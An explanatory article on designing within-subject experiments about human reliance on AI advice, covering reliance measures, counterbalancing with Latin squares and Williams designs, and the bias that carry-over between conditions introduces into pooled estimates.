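# Within-subject experiments on human reliance on AI advice: order of conditions, carry-over, and equal or unequal information

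## How studies of reliance on AI advice are run

Reliance on AI advice is how closely a person's decisions follow an AI system's recommendations. Psychologists and computer scientists study it by giving people a series of cases to decide, showing them an AI's recommendation on some or all of the cases, and scoring their decisions against answers the experimenter already has. In a within-subject experiment, each participant works under two or more conditions, such as with and without the AI, and the researcher compares each person's results between conditions.

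In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) write that the dominant way to pair predictive AI with human experts is for the AI to recommend and the human to decide. This can fail when people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance).

### The basic experiment

Every experiment of this kind has a case (a photograph, a medical scan, a loan application), a piece of advice, a final judgment and a correct answer. Most also ask for a first judgment before the advice appears. Psychologists developed this sequence to study how people take advice from one another and named it the judge–advisor system, with the participant as judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI and found that 20 used this sequence.

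He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) ran a typical study in *Knowing About Knowing*. Participants read a short paragraph and chose one of four answers to a logic question about it. They then saw the question again, with the AI's answer next to their own, and could keep or change their choice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a study of financial decisions, the second screen opened with the participant's first choice already selected, and the participant could confirm or change it.

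Researchers don't need a real AI to run these studies. In one study, He and colleagues set the advice to be right on four of every six questions, and about seven of the 22 experiments in the review simulated the AI outright. Scripting the advice makes a study somewhat less realistic but lets the researcher choose exactly which cases the AI gets wrong.

Asking participants for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice can itself reduce over-reliance, because they have already thought about the case. It also differs from work settings, where the recommendation is often on the screen from the start. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers considered this two-step procedure somewhat artificial and left out the first judgment in their 2022 paper, *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*.

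In one study, researchers recruited 132 people online to sort 256 photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. The researchers added visual noise to the photographs at eight levels, from none to severe. For 192 of the images, a panel beside the picture showed the AI's guesses, with darker green indicating greater confidence. The panel stayed blank for the other 64. Participants chose a category, rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and then saw the right answer. Each person saw each image once.

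Unless participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers cannot tell whether someone who answered "bear" when the AI favoured "bear" was following the AI or saw a bear themselves. The researchers therefore had to infer reliance from accuracy. Participants were more accurate with the AI than without it, even when the AI was less accurate than people working alone. They were also more accurate than that AI, which they could not have been by copying it. With more accurate AIs, participants' accuracy was closer to the AI's own, so the evidence against copying is weaker.

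### Measuring reliance on a numerical estimate

Where the judgment is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everybody then received the same advice, 163 pounds (the true answer was 164), and guessed again. Some participants were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds and then 151 moved 8 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 8/20, or 0.4. Staying at 143 would give 0, and adopting 163 would give 1. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm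 and 0.30 when it was attributed to earlier participants.

In some cases the formula gives no weight, or one outside the range from 0 to 1. If the first guess equals the advice of 163, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. A participant who moves away from the advice, from 143 to 139, gets −0.2, and one who moves past it, from 143 to 168, gets 1.25. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, put such results at perhaps under 5% of cases. First guesses very close to the advice are a bigger problem, because the tiny denominator can make the weight very large. Someone who moves from 162 to 165 changes the guess by only three pounds but gets a weight of 3.

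Researchers handle extreme values of the weight on advice in different ways, and the choice affects the result. Logg and colleagues set values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. They dropped rounds in which the first forecast was within five units of the advice, limited the remaining ratios to the range 0 to 1, and averaged them. This gave 0.38 for advice labelled as coming from an organisation's own AI. When they instead used least squares to fit a single weight to all the rounds together, they got 0.65 for the same condition.

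Much of the gap can come from arithmetic. A least-squares fit weights each round by the square of the distance between the first forecast and the advice. Suppose a person moves 0.2 of the way toward advice 10 units away in one round, and 0.8 of the way toward advice 100 units away in another. The plain average is 0.5, but the fitted weight is 0.79 because the second round counts a hundred times as much. Both figures are correct, but the average describes a typical round, while the fit mainly describes rounds with large disagreements. Comparing two studies that used different versions therefore means very little. The formula also needs checking, because Raees and Papangelis print it with the numerator and denominator swapped, which would turn the 0.4 above into 2.5.

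The average weight people give to advice can also differ from every individual's weight. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a meta-analysis that found a mean of 0.39 across studies, but they note that individual weights tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. If 61 out of 100 people ignored the advice and 39 adopted it fully, the mean would also be 0.39. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* points out that people may make some use of advice even when they give it a weight of 0. For example, they might keep their original estimate and become more confident in it.

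The weight also does not show whether the person was right to move toward the advice. When judge and advisor are about equally accurate, averaging the two estimates (a weight of 0.5) usually works best. In the photograph task the advice was one pound off, so nearly everyone would have done better with a weight close to 1, though participants could not have known that. Whether someone relies too little on advice depends on how good the advice is and on what the person already knows.

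### Measuring reliance on a yes/no decision

Suppose a participant must judge whether a video is a deepfake. The participant answers that it is genuine, the AI's advice is that it is fake, and the participant then keeps the first answer or switches. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two is right when they disagree. The participant can keep or switch in either case, so there are four possible outcomes.

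| First judgment | Advice | Final judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Advice corrects an error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Person correctly refuses the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

If the video is fake, the participant falls in one of the first two rows. Switching corrects the error, and keeping "genuine" is under-reliance. If the video is genuine, keeping the answer is a correct refusal and switching is over-reliance. When a question has more than two options, as in the logic questions of He and colleagues, the person and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong.

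Studies commonly use two measures to summarize reliance across cases. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. If a participant judges 20 videos, disagrees with the AI at first on 6, and switches on 2 of those, the final decisions match the advice on 16 videos. The agreement fraction is then 16/20, or 0.8, and the switch fraction is 2/6, or 0.33. The high agreement fraction can suggest heavy reliance even though 14 of the 16 matches were there before the participant saw any advice.

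Researchers learn most about reliance when the advice disagrees with the participant's initial answer. In a pre-study for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of ten students changed an answer that the advice agreed with, and the researchers decided to show advice in the main experiment only when it contradicted the participant. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that also counts some cases of agreement as over-reliance. Under it, a person who starts out wrong, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it has over-relied, even though the advice didn't change the answer.

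The switch fraction also doesn't show whether people switched when they should have. Two participants may each switch on 2 of 6 disagreements, one participant when the AI is right and the other when it is wrong. He and colleagues also report how often people who were wrong adopted correct advice and how often people who were right refused incorrect advice. Berger and colleagues estimated similar quantities across ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

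People switched to the AI's advice 20% of the time when it was wrong and 34% of the time when it was right, so they could tell wrong advice from right only a little. They rejected wrong advice 80% of the time mostly because they tended to keep their own answers. This tendency made them less accurate, because the AI was right in the larger share of the disagreements.

All of these measure reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. People may rely on a system they distrust because they have to use it, and how far reliance indicates trust is disputed.

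### Comparing people with themselves

A between-subject design gives each participant one condition and compares the groups. A within-subject design gives each participant two or more conditions. Many experiments are mixed, including the noisy-image study. Every participant classified images at every noise level, with and without AI, but the researchers had trained three AIs (one worse than people at the task, one about equal, one better) and gave each to a separate group of 44.

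Logg and colleagues took a first and a final judgment from every participant, but each participant saw only one label. The figures of 0.45 and 0.30 therefore come from different people, so taking two judgments from each person did not by itself make the design within-subject.

Within-subject experiments need fewer participants because they compare each person with themselves. Suppose Ana classifies 90% of images correctly with the AI and 80% without it, while Ben classifies 70% correctly with it and 60% without it. The AI improves each person's accuracy by ten percentage points. If a between-subject experiment happened to assign Ben to the AI group and Ana to the other, accuracy would be 70% with the AI and 80% without it, wrongly suggesting that the AI does harm. Large groups make such a misleading result rare, but the researcher has to pay for more participants. A within-subject experiment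 would measure the ten-point improvement in each person separately.

In symbols, write the score of person *i* in condition *c* as

score = *m*(*c*) + *s*(*i*) + *e*(*i*,*c*)

A person's score in one condition can be written as *m* + *s* + *e*, where *m* is the average for the condition, *s* is whatever is stable about the person, and *e* is the rest. Subtracting a person's score in one condition from their score in the other removes *s*, which includes skill at the task and, when both conditions involve advice, a general readiness to follow it. If the scores vary equally in both conditions, a between-subject experiment needs 2/(1 − *r*) times as many people as a within-subject one for the same precision, where *r* is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. When *r* is 0, it needs twice as many because each participant supplies one score instead of two. It needs four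 times as many when *r* is 0.5 and ten times as many when *r* is 0.8.

Some differences between people remain after the subtraction. If the AI helps Ben more than it helps Ana, that difference stays in *e*, and the researcher still needs enough people to average over it.

### Why the order of conditions matters

Within-subject experiments assume that people behave in a condition as they would have if it had come at another point in the session. An order effect is any change in responses caused by when a condition comes, and it has several sources. Practice improves people's performance as the session goes on, while fatigue and boredom worsen it or make people more likely to accept whatever is on the screen. Experience with the AI can also change their opinion of it. For example, a participant who sees it mistake a dog for a bear may discount its next guess. Someone who sees the same case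 twice may remember and repeat their own earlier answer or the AI's. Participants who have seen two conditions can also compare them, so an AI without explanations may seem worse after one with explanations than it would have seemed alone.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed each image only once, so participants could not rely on memory of a case, but order could still affect the results in other ways. Everyone classified 48 images with the AI and then 16 without it, and completed this cycle four times, so the images without the AI came on average 32 places later in the session. This order would make the AI look less useful than it was if participants steadily improved, or more useful if they tired. Alternating the conditions limited the problem, since a single block of 192 images with the AI followed by one of 64 without it would have increased the average gap to 128 places. But every block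 without the AI came right after 48 images with it, and participants may have learned from the AI what a badly distorted clock looks like. That would be carry-over, the effect of an earlier condition on responses in a later one, which can bias the estimated difference between conditions.

Liu and Sinchaisri also used one order for everybody. Participants received advice first from the organisation's AI, then from a personal AI assistant, and finally from a human expert. The fitted weights were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, respectively. People may have relied more on the organisation's AI, or they may have relied more on whichever advice came first. The forecasting tasks also changed with the source, and the researchers note that they cannot separate these explanations because the order was fixed. In the study by He and colleagues, by contrast, each participant answered two batches of six questions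 in random order, and the questions were shuffled within each batch.

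## Counterbalancing the order of conditions, cases and AI errors

Participants who work both with and without an AI have to do one first. Counterbalancing assigns different orders to different participants so that each condition appears equally often in each position. If half the participants start with the AI and half start without it, any general improvement over the session raises both averages by the same amount.

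### Choosing the orders

The most thorough scheme uses every possible order. Two conditions have 2 orders, three have 6 and four have 24 (any of the four can come first, any of the remaining three second, and so on). Five conditions have 120, so an experiment with 60 participants could not use each order even once.

Many researchers instead draw a random order for each participant. This balances the orders on average, but they can still be uneven in any one experiment. If 20 people each toss a coin to decide whether the AI comes first or second, the split is 13 to 7 or more uneven about a quarter of the time. Suppose 13 of them get the AI second, and practice adds 4 points to scores in whichever condition comes second. Practice then adds 2.6 points to the average with the AI and 1.4 to the average without it, so the AI looks 1.2 points better than it is. The researcher can prevent this by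 randomly assigning exactly ten people to each order.

A Latin square balances positions with far fewer orders. It is a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. Richardson (2018), in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, describes an early example from 1788, in which the French agronomist Cretté de Palluel fed four diets to sheep of four breeds and slaughtered them over four months. Each month he slaughtered one sheep of each breed and one on each diet. In an experiment on AI advice, each row is an order of conditions and each column is a position in the session. Four conditions need only 4 of the 24 possible orders, for example ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC.

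*Synergistic effects of action observation and object affordance on cortical excitability*, a protocol for an experiment with stroke patients, uses these four orders. Each condition appears once in each position, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, and A never comes directly after B. If A were an AI that makes glaring mistakes, the carry-over would mostly affect B.

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to avoid this. In a Williams design, each condition also directly follows every other condition equally often. The recipe in the CBU statistics Wiki's *Counterbalancing for immediate sequential effects* starts from the square above and rearranges its columns, taking the first, the second, the last and then the third:

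| Order | Conditions | Direct successions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B D C | AB, BD, DC |
| 2 | B C A D | BC, CA, AD |
| 3 | C D B A | CD, DB, BA |
| 4 | D A C B | DA, AC, CB |

Four conditions form twelve ordered pairs, and each pair appears once in the right-hand column. If the letters A to D are placed around a circle, the first order moves forward one place (A to B), then two (B to D), then three (D past A and B to C). The other orders follow the same three moves from different starting letters. Each move therefore starts once from each letter, so each letter is followed once by each of the others.

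The same method fails when the number of conditions is odd. With three conditions, the possible moves are one place and two places. Together they go all the way round the circle, so an order that used both would return to its starting letter: A, B, A. With five conditions the moves add up to ten places, which is two full circles, and the order again ends where it began. The usual solution is to add a second square with every order reversed. (Irregular single squares do exist for some larger odd numbers, such as nine.)

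| Conditions | Every order | Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 720 | 6 | 6 |

With three conditions, a Williams design needs all six possible orders, as many as full counterbalancing. With four, it needs only four orders, the same number as an ordinary cyclic Latin square, so there is little reason to use the cyclic square. The number of participants should be a multiple of the number of orders.

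A Williams design balances only the condition that came directly before. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, a page from a statistics course, defends this as normal practice on the grounds that if the condition just before has a negligible effect, earlier ones usually do too. That is reasonable for a drug that leaves the body, but an opinion about an AI may not fade. A participant who loses faith in the first block may still distrust the advice in the fourth. The four-condition square offers some protection because CDBA is ABDC backwards and DACB is BCAD backwards, so each condition comes somewhere before each other condition in half of the orders. Williams also found designs that balance every earlier condition, as long as their effects are additive, but these take 12 orders for four conditions and 20 for five.

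The analysis should account for how the orders were chosen. Richardson credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with bringing Latin squares into modern experiments in 1925, and reports that psychologists have mostly ignored two of Fisher's rules, one of which is to pick the square at random. A square picked at random may lack the special property of a Williams design, but a researcher can keep the Williams pattern and randomly assign the conditions to its letters. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), which applies Williams designs to evaluations by AI, makes a new random assignment for each copy of the square.

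Fisher's other rule is to include the rows and columns in the analysis. In a trial of five treatments on a field of beets, the rows and columns of the field accounted for 70% of the variation in yield. Removing their effects cut the unexplained variance from 335 to 146, which makes a real difference between treatments much easier to detect. In an experiment on AI advice, the equivalent is to include each condition's position in the session, so that the effects of practice and fatigue are not counted as noise.

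Balance can also disappear after assignment, when researchers drop participants. He and colleagues excluded 65 of their 314 recruits for failing attention checks, and such exclusions may not fall evenly across orders. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, tested the effect of unequal groups using data from a survey experiment with 227 people in one order and 226 in the other. They copied one group's data to make the split two to one. A simple average of everyone's own difference between conditions then moved from −0.278 to −0.269, because the larger group counted for more. Researchers can avoid this shift by calculating the difference between conditions separately for each position and averaging the two results with equal weight. A regression with terms for position and for its interaction with the condition does the same thing, and gave −0.278 for both versions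 of the data.

### Blocks or mixed trials

Suppose participants decide 40 cases, 20 with advice from one AI and 20 with advice from another. The researcher can present each AI's 20 cases as a block, or mix the two sets so that the AI changes from case to case.

In a blocked experiment, each person carries over effects only from the first AI to the second, and only participants who had the opposite order can offset this. In a mixed experiment, advice from each AI repeatedly follows advice from the other, so both of a person's averages contain some carry-over. Carry-over can still distort the result. For example, if a mistake by the worse AI makes participants doubt the next piece of advice, whichever AI gives it, they rely less on both AIs and the measured difference in reliance shrinks.

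Random mixing does not make each condition follow every condition exactly equally often either. Brooks, in *Counterbalancing for serial order carryover effects in experimental condition orders*, gives an invented example in which condition A scores 100 after another A and 10 after a B, so the average for A depends on how often the random sequence repeats A. For each condition to follow every condition, including itself, equally often, the number of trials must be one more than a multiple of the square of the number of conditions. For three conditions, the shortest such sequence has ten trials, for example AABCCBBACA, which contains all nine possible pairs once. With two AIs, exact balance is possible with 41 cases but not with 40. Brooks provides an algorithm that generates these sequences for any number of conditions.

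Mixing also makes it easier for participants to notice what the researcher is varying. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, calls this sensitization and gives the example of an experiment on lighting and work rate, where workers who see the lights change may guess the hypothesis and respond to their guess. An explanation that appears beside every second piece of advice is also hard to miss, whereas in a blocked experiment it appears or disappears only once. Greenwald suggests changing the lights too slowly for anyone to notice, or changing irrelevant things as well.

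*Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, a study of how people rate sentences, mixed 120 test sentences with 252 irrelevant ones to hide its manipulation. Participants never saw two test sentences in a row. The transitions between types of sentence followed a Williams design, and each test sentence appeared equally often in each of four conditions across participants. The full scheme required the number of participants to be a multiple of 24.

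The strongest reason for using blocks in research on AI advice is that people need a run of cases to form a view of an AI. If one AI is right 90% of the time and another 60%, participants who see them alternate may treat them as a single AI that is right 75% of the time. If they then rely on both equally, the researcher cannot conclude that people ignore an AI's accuracy. Blocks also suit questionnaires better, because participants can rate an AI after a run of cases with only that AI. Mixing conditions suits questions about a single piece of advice, such as whether people follow it more when the screen shows high confidence.

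Greenwald judges a design by whether it resembles the setting to which the results should apply. Readers of a newspaper's opinion pages read several sources in quick succession, so an experiment on the credibility of sources can reasonably mix them. A clinician who uses one diagnostic system all day is more like a participant in a long block of a single condition.

### Balancing the cases

People may remember a case they have already decided, so researchers usually give each condition its own cases. The cases themselves can then bias the comparison. Suppose people working alone get 70% of batch 1 right and 60% of batch 2. If everyone does batch 1 alone and batch 2 with the AI, an AI that adds ten percentage points will seem to add nothing. Four groups solve the problem:

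| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone, batch 1 | With AI, batch 2 |
| 2 | Alone, batch 2 | With AI, batch 1 |
| 3 | With AI, batch 1 | Alone, batch 2 |
| 4 | With AI, batch 2 | Alone, batch 1 |

With only groups 1 and 3, each condition would still get both batches and both positions, but batch 1 would always come first, so the researcher could not tell whether scores changed through practice or because batch 2 was harder. For experiments with more conditions, *A method for simultaneously counterbalancing condition order and assignment of stimulus materials* (Zeelenberg and Pecher, 2014) provides Latin squares that balance the order of conditions and the assignment of cases together.

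It is easy to balance the materials across conditions but forget to balance the order of the conditions. Richardson describes a 1939 study in which a teacher named Nisbet compared four ways of testing spelling. Nisbet sorted 100 words into four lists of similar difficulty and rotated them, so that each of four groups of pupils had each list once and each test used every list. But all the groups apparently took the four tests in the same order, so any effect of practice or boredom was mixed up with the differences between tests.

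Researchers can also try to make the batches equally hard. He and colleagues piloted 30 of their logic questions on ten people, then used the answers of the six who passed the attention checks to build two six-question batches with similar average accuracy. The match is therefore based on at most 36 answers per batch. With so few answers, the batches' true average accuracy could easily differ by ten percentage points, so it still mattered that the researchers randomised which batch came first.

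Their main within-subject comparison was between participants' answers before and after a tutorial that showed them their mistakes, so the order could not be counterbalanced. The researchers therefore gave other participants the same tutorial questions without feedback, to measure how much people change without it. One of their analyses left out this comparison group. Among people who took the tutorial, those who had underestimated their score on the first batch fell from 73% correct to 55% on the second. The researchers attribute the fall to the tutorial. But people who underestimate their score have often done unusually well, and they would tend to drop back towards the overall average of 57% even without a tutorial. Comparing them with underestimators in the comparison group would have separated the two explanations.

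Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, instead used the same cases twice. Their 26 participants either guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 or guessed professions from short biographies. Each participant decided 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with an AI, in a new random order. For eight cases, the AI's prediction came with an explanation based on features of the case, and for the other eight, with similar past examples. The researchers randomised which type of explanation came first.

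Using the same cases makes difficulty equal with and without the AI and lets the researchers see where each person initially disagreed with it. Participants often didn't notice the repeats, so memory is less of a concern. But everyone worked alone first, so any gain with the AI also includes the benefit of a second look at the case. Participants also had to think aloud only when they used the AI. The design is therefore better suited to comparing the two explanations than to comparing work with and without the AI. Reversing the order would not have helped much, because participants who had already seen the AI's answers could not give an independent first judgment.

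### Balancing the AI's errors

Two conditions with equally hard cases can still differ in how often the AI is wrong. All three teams therefore fixed the number of errors: He and colleagues used two in each batch of six, Chen and colleagues used three in each set of eight, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used three in each block. Chen and colleagues used real AI models that were right on 81% of new income cases and 75% of new biographies, but picked cases on which the models did worse, so the advice in the experiment was right only 62.5% of the time. This gave them more errors to study, but it also made wariness an appropriate response to the advice participants saw.

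The position of the errors within a block also matters if early mistakes affect how people treat later advice. If a researcher shuffles six questions and the AI is wrong on two of them, a third of participants get wrong advice on the first question, and a fifth see both errors in the first three. Over many participants these differences even out between conditions, but they add noise. Buçinca and colleagues instead fixed the positions of the AI's errors and randomised the order of the questions. Every participant then sees the errors at the same points, but the results might not hold for an AI that errs earlier or later.

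The AI's errors should not fall mainly on the hardest cases, because participants may then follow wrong advice only because they have no idea of the answer. When the advice is scripted, the researcher can give half the participants right advice on a case and the other half wrong advice on the same case. This is not possible with a real model's advice, because the model is either right or wrong on a given case. Buçinca and colleagues could check whether the errors fell on harder cases because some of their participants had no AI. The task was to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement. Participants without the AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the questions on which the AI erred, compared with 42% of all questions, so the errors were not concentrated on unusually hard meals.

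### When nobody sees every condition

Buçinca and colleagues tested nine conditions, including one without AI, several that showed the AI's explanation immediately, and others that made people think first, for example with a 30-second wait. Each participant saw two conditions, each in a block of 13 questions that began with a practice question, and the session took about 15 minutes. Seeing all nine would have meant answering 117 questions, which would have taken more than an hour at the same pace.

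Giving each participant only two of the nine conditions left the design less balanced. Nine conditions form 72 ordered pairs, and the researchers recruited 260 people, an average of fewer than four per pair. Some participants saw both an immediate explanation and a design that made them think first, so the two kinds could be compared within the same person. Others saw two designs of the same kind, so their results could only be compared with other people's. The researchers combined both sorts of evidence in a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each condition while allowing for differences in people's general level. The model did not account for whether a condition came in the first or second block, so only random assignment protected the comparison from practice effects.

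### Order effects that differ by direction

Even perfect counterbalancing removes order effects from the comparison only if they are the same in both directions, as when people get equally tired whichever condition they start with. *Carryover Effects*, a page from an online statistics text, gives an example in which they differ. Condition A scores 8 when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, while condition B scores 5 and 15. With equal numbers of people in each order, A averages 9 and B averages 10, so B looks slightly better, even though it scored three points lower than A when each came first.

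Comparisons between working with and without an AI are especially prone to unequal carry-over. Someone who starts with the AI may learn from its answers and do better alone afterwards, while someone who starts alone carries over only their own practice. Liu and Zhang show that averaging over the two orders gives the right answer only if the average carry-over is the same in both, which assigning equal numbers of people to each order does not ensure.

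## What carry-over does to the estimated effect

When carry-over differs between the two orders of an experiment, the estimated effect averaged over both orders is off by half that difference. Liu and Zhang derive this from a two-period model in which some participants have the conditions in one order and the rest in the other.

### The carry-over gap

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people switch to an AI's advice more often when it comes with an explanation. Half the participants get explanations only in the first block of cases, and the other half only in the second. Let τ (tau) be the true average effect of the explanation, and let *b*1 and *b*2 be the average switch fractions in the first and second blocks with no explanation and no carry-over. Let *c*(E) be how much a first block with explanations changes the average switch fraction in the second block, and *c*(N) how much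 a first block without them changes it.

| Order | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | *b*1 + τ | *b*2 + *c*(E) |
| Explanation second | *b*1 | *b*2 + τ + *c*(N) |

In the first block, the difference between people with and without the explanation is τ. In the second block it is τ + δ, where δ (delta) = *c*(N) − *c*(E) is the carry-over gap. The pooled estimate is the average of the two differences, τ + δ/2. Practice and fatigue change *b*2, but *b*2 cancels in the subtraction as long as they affect everyone equally.

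Suppose people switch in 30% of disagreements without explanations and in 40% with them, so τ is 10 points. People who saw the explanations first keep 6 of those points after the explanations are removed, perhaps because they have learned which cases the AI handles well. In the second block, they switch 36% of the time, while people seeing explanations for the first time switch 40%. The difference is 10 points in the first block and 4 in the second, so the gap δ is −6 and the pooled estimate is 7.

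Carry-over does not bias the estimated effect if it is equal in both orders. If a first block with the AI, with or without explanations, raised everyone's rate of switching by 6 percentage points, the second-block averages would be 36% and 46%, and the difference would still be 10 points. Carry-over can vary between individuals as long as its average is the same in both orders. Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, arrived at the same condition for medical trials.

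If people keep part of an effect and nothing else carries over, the pooled estimate cannot fall below half the true effect. If they kept all 10 points, the second-block difference would be zero and the pooled estimate would be 5. Other kinds of carry-over can distort the estimate more. In the statistics text's example at the end of the previous section, condition A was 3 points above B when each came first and 5 points below it when each came second. The gap between the two differences was −8, and the pooled estimate was −1, which has the wrong sign.

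The gap can also be positive. People who have worked through a block without explanations may attend especially closely to explanations when they appear, and pooling then overstates the effect.

### Carry-over or a changing effect

A smaller difference in the second block may be due to carry-over, or the explanation may matter less later in the session. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015), a paper on experiments with users of online services, points out that two groups in opposite orders are not enough to separate these possibilities. It proposes adding two groups that each stay in one condition throughout.

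The table compares two accounts of the example. In one, 6 points carry over, while in the other there is no carry-over, but in the second block practice makes everyone 6 points more likely to switch and the explanation's effect falls from 10 points to 4.

| Group | First block | Second block, with carry-over | Second block, with a weaker effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then none | 40% | 36% | 36% |
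| None, then explanation | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| None in both | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| Explanation in both | 40% | 46% | 40% |

The first two groups behave identically under both accounts, so the accounts can be distinguished only by adding the other groups. The pooled estimate of 7 is the correct average for the session if the effect really weakens during it, but is too low if people carried something over. Adding the groups reduces precision, because only half the participants then see both conditions.

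A researcher can also put a washout between the two blocks, a pause meant to let the effect of the first condition fade. If everyone works without explanations during the pause and the researcher keeps scoring their decisions, any remaining difference between the groups measures the carry-over directly. In medicine, crossover trials mostly test treatments that stop working when the patient stops taking them. Even there, Shi and Ye discuss an HIV prevention trial that had no washout because leaving people at risk without an effective drug would have been unethical. A pause is harmless in an experiment on AI advice, but there is little reason to expect people to forget in ten minutes what they learned about an AI.

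### What pooling gains

Since the first block alone gives τ without bias, a cautious researcher could discard the second block, but the estimate would be less precise. Liu and Zhang calculated the loss of precision for the survey experiment with 227 people in one order and 226 in the other. In that experiment, from *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021), people answered on a three-point scale whether they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". Support was lower for "welfare", by 0.278 points (standard error 0.033) in the pooled estimate and 0.289 points (standard error 0.070) in the first period alone.

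The researchers would have needed about 2,000 people instead of 453 to get a standard error of 0.033 from the first period alone.

Pooling does not always help. With equal groups, it gives a smaller standard error when

*C* > (*V*2 − 3*V*1) / 2

where *V*1 and *V*2 are the variances of people's scores in the first and second periods and *C* is the covariance between them, which is positive when people who score high in one period also tend to score high in the other. If the second period is no noisier than the first, the condition holds for practically any covariance. If people's two scores were unrelated, the second period's variance would have to be more than three times the first's before pooling did worse. That could happen if many participants stopped paying attention halfway through, but it seems to be unusual. Pooling was more precise in all eight papers with significant pooled estimates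 that Liu and Zhang reviewed.

A more precise estimate can still be worse if it is biased enough. In the reliance example, the pooled estimate is 3 points too low. If pooling also halves the standard error, the pooled estimate is typically closer to the truth as long as the standard error from the first block alone is above about 3.5 points. When individual switch fractions have a standard deviation of 30 points, this is the case in experiments with fewer than about 300 participants. In larger experiments, the estimate from the first block alone is typically closer.

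Willan and Pater (1986), in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, calculated how much carry-over it would take to make giving each patient only one treatment a better choice than giving each patient both. They concluded that in many situations the amount was large and unlikely to occur, although many authors had advised researchers to give only one treatment per patient whenever they suspected carry-over.

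### Why testing for carry-over first fails

One obvious plan has two faults. The researcher tests whether the gap differs from zero, pools the two periods if the result is not significant, and otherwise uses only the first. They then report the ordinary confidence interval for the chosen estimate. Willan and Pater examined this plan as Grizzle's procedure, and other statisticians call it the two-step or two-stage procedure.

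One problem is that the test for carry-over is weak. To estimate the gap, a researcher in effect adds each participant's two scores and compares the totals between the orders. In the reliance example, the totals are 40 + 36 = 76 and 30 + 40 = 70, so the gap is −6. Adding the scores counts stable differences between people twice, whereas subtracting one score from the other would remove them. The test is therefore a noisy between-subject comparison.

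In the welfare experiment, Liu and Zhang found that a carry-over gap had to be 1.71 times as large as a treatment effect to have the same chance of detection. With 453 people, data from the first period would reveal a treatment effect as small as 0.20 points 80% of the time, but a gap would have to be 0.34 points to be detected as often. A gap of that size would move the pooled estimate by 0.17 points, more than half of the 0.278-point effect estimated in the experiment, and the test would miss it one time in five.

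They also showed this by altering the data. They subtracted 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had the "welfare" wording first, and left the other order unchanged. This added 0.20 to the gap and shrank the pooled estimate from −0.278 to −0.178. The test result was again not significant, so a researcher who relied on it would have pooled the data.

A study with enough people for a trustworthy test of carry-over would not need the test, because it could detect the treatment effect from the first period alone. This is true if people's scores in the two periods are not negatively related and the gap is no larger than the effect, since the test for a gap is then less powerful than the first-period test for the effect. The statistician Byron Brown had made a similar point in 1980 in *The crossover experiment for clinical trials*. In Brown's worked example, the carry-over test needed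 ten times as many patients as a single-period trial needed to detect the treatment effect.

The other fault would remain even if no gap existed. Suppose the explanation adds 10 points and nothing carries over, but the people who get it first happen to be 8 points more likely to switch with or without it. They switch 48% of the time with the explanation and 38% without it, while the other group switches 30% without it and 40% with it. The difference is 18 points in the first block and 2 in the second. The average is 10, because the imbalance cancels. But the estimated gap is −16, and if that is significant, the researcher discards the second block and reports 18. So researchers who use the test tend to report the first-block estimate in the samples where chance has pushed it furthest from the true effect.

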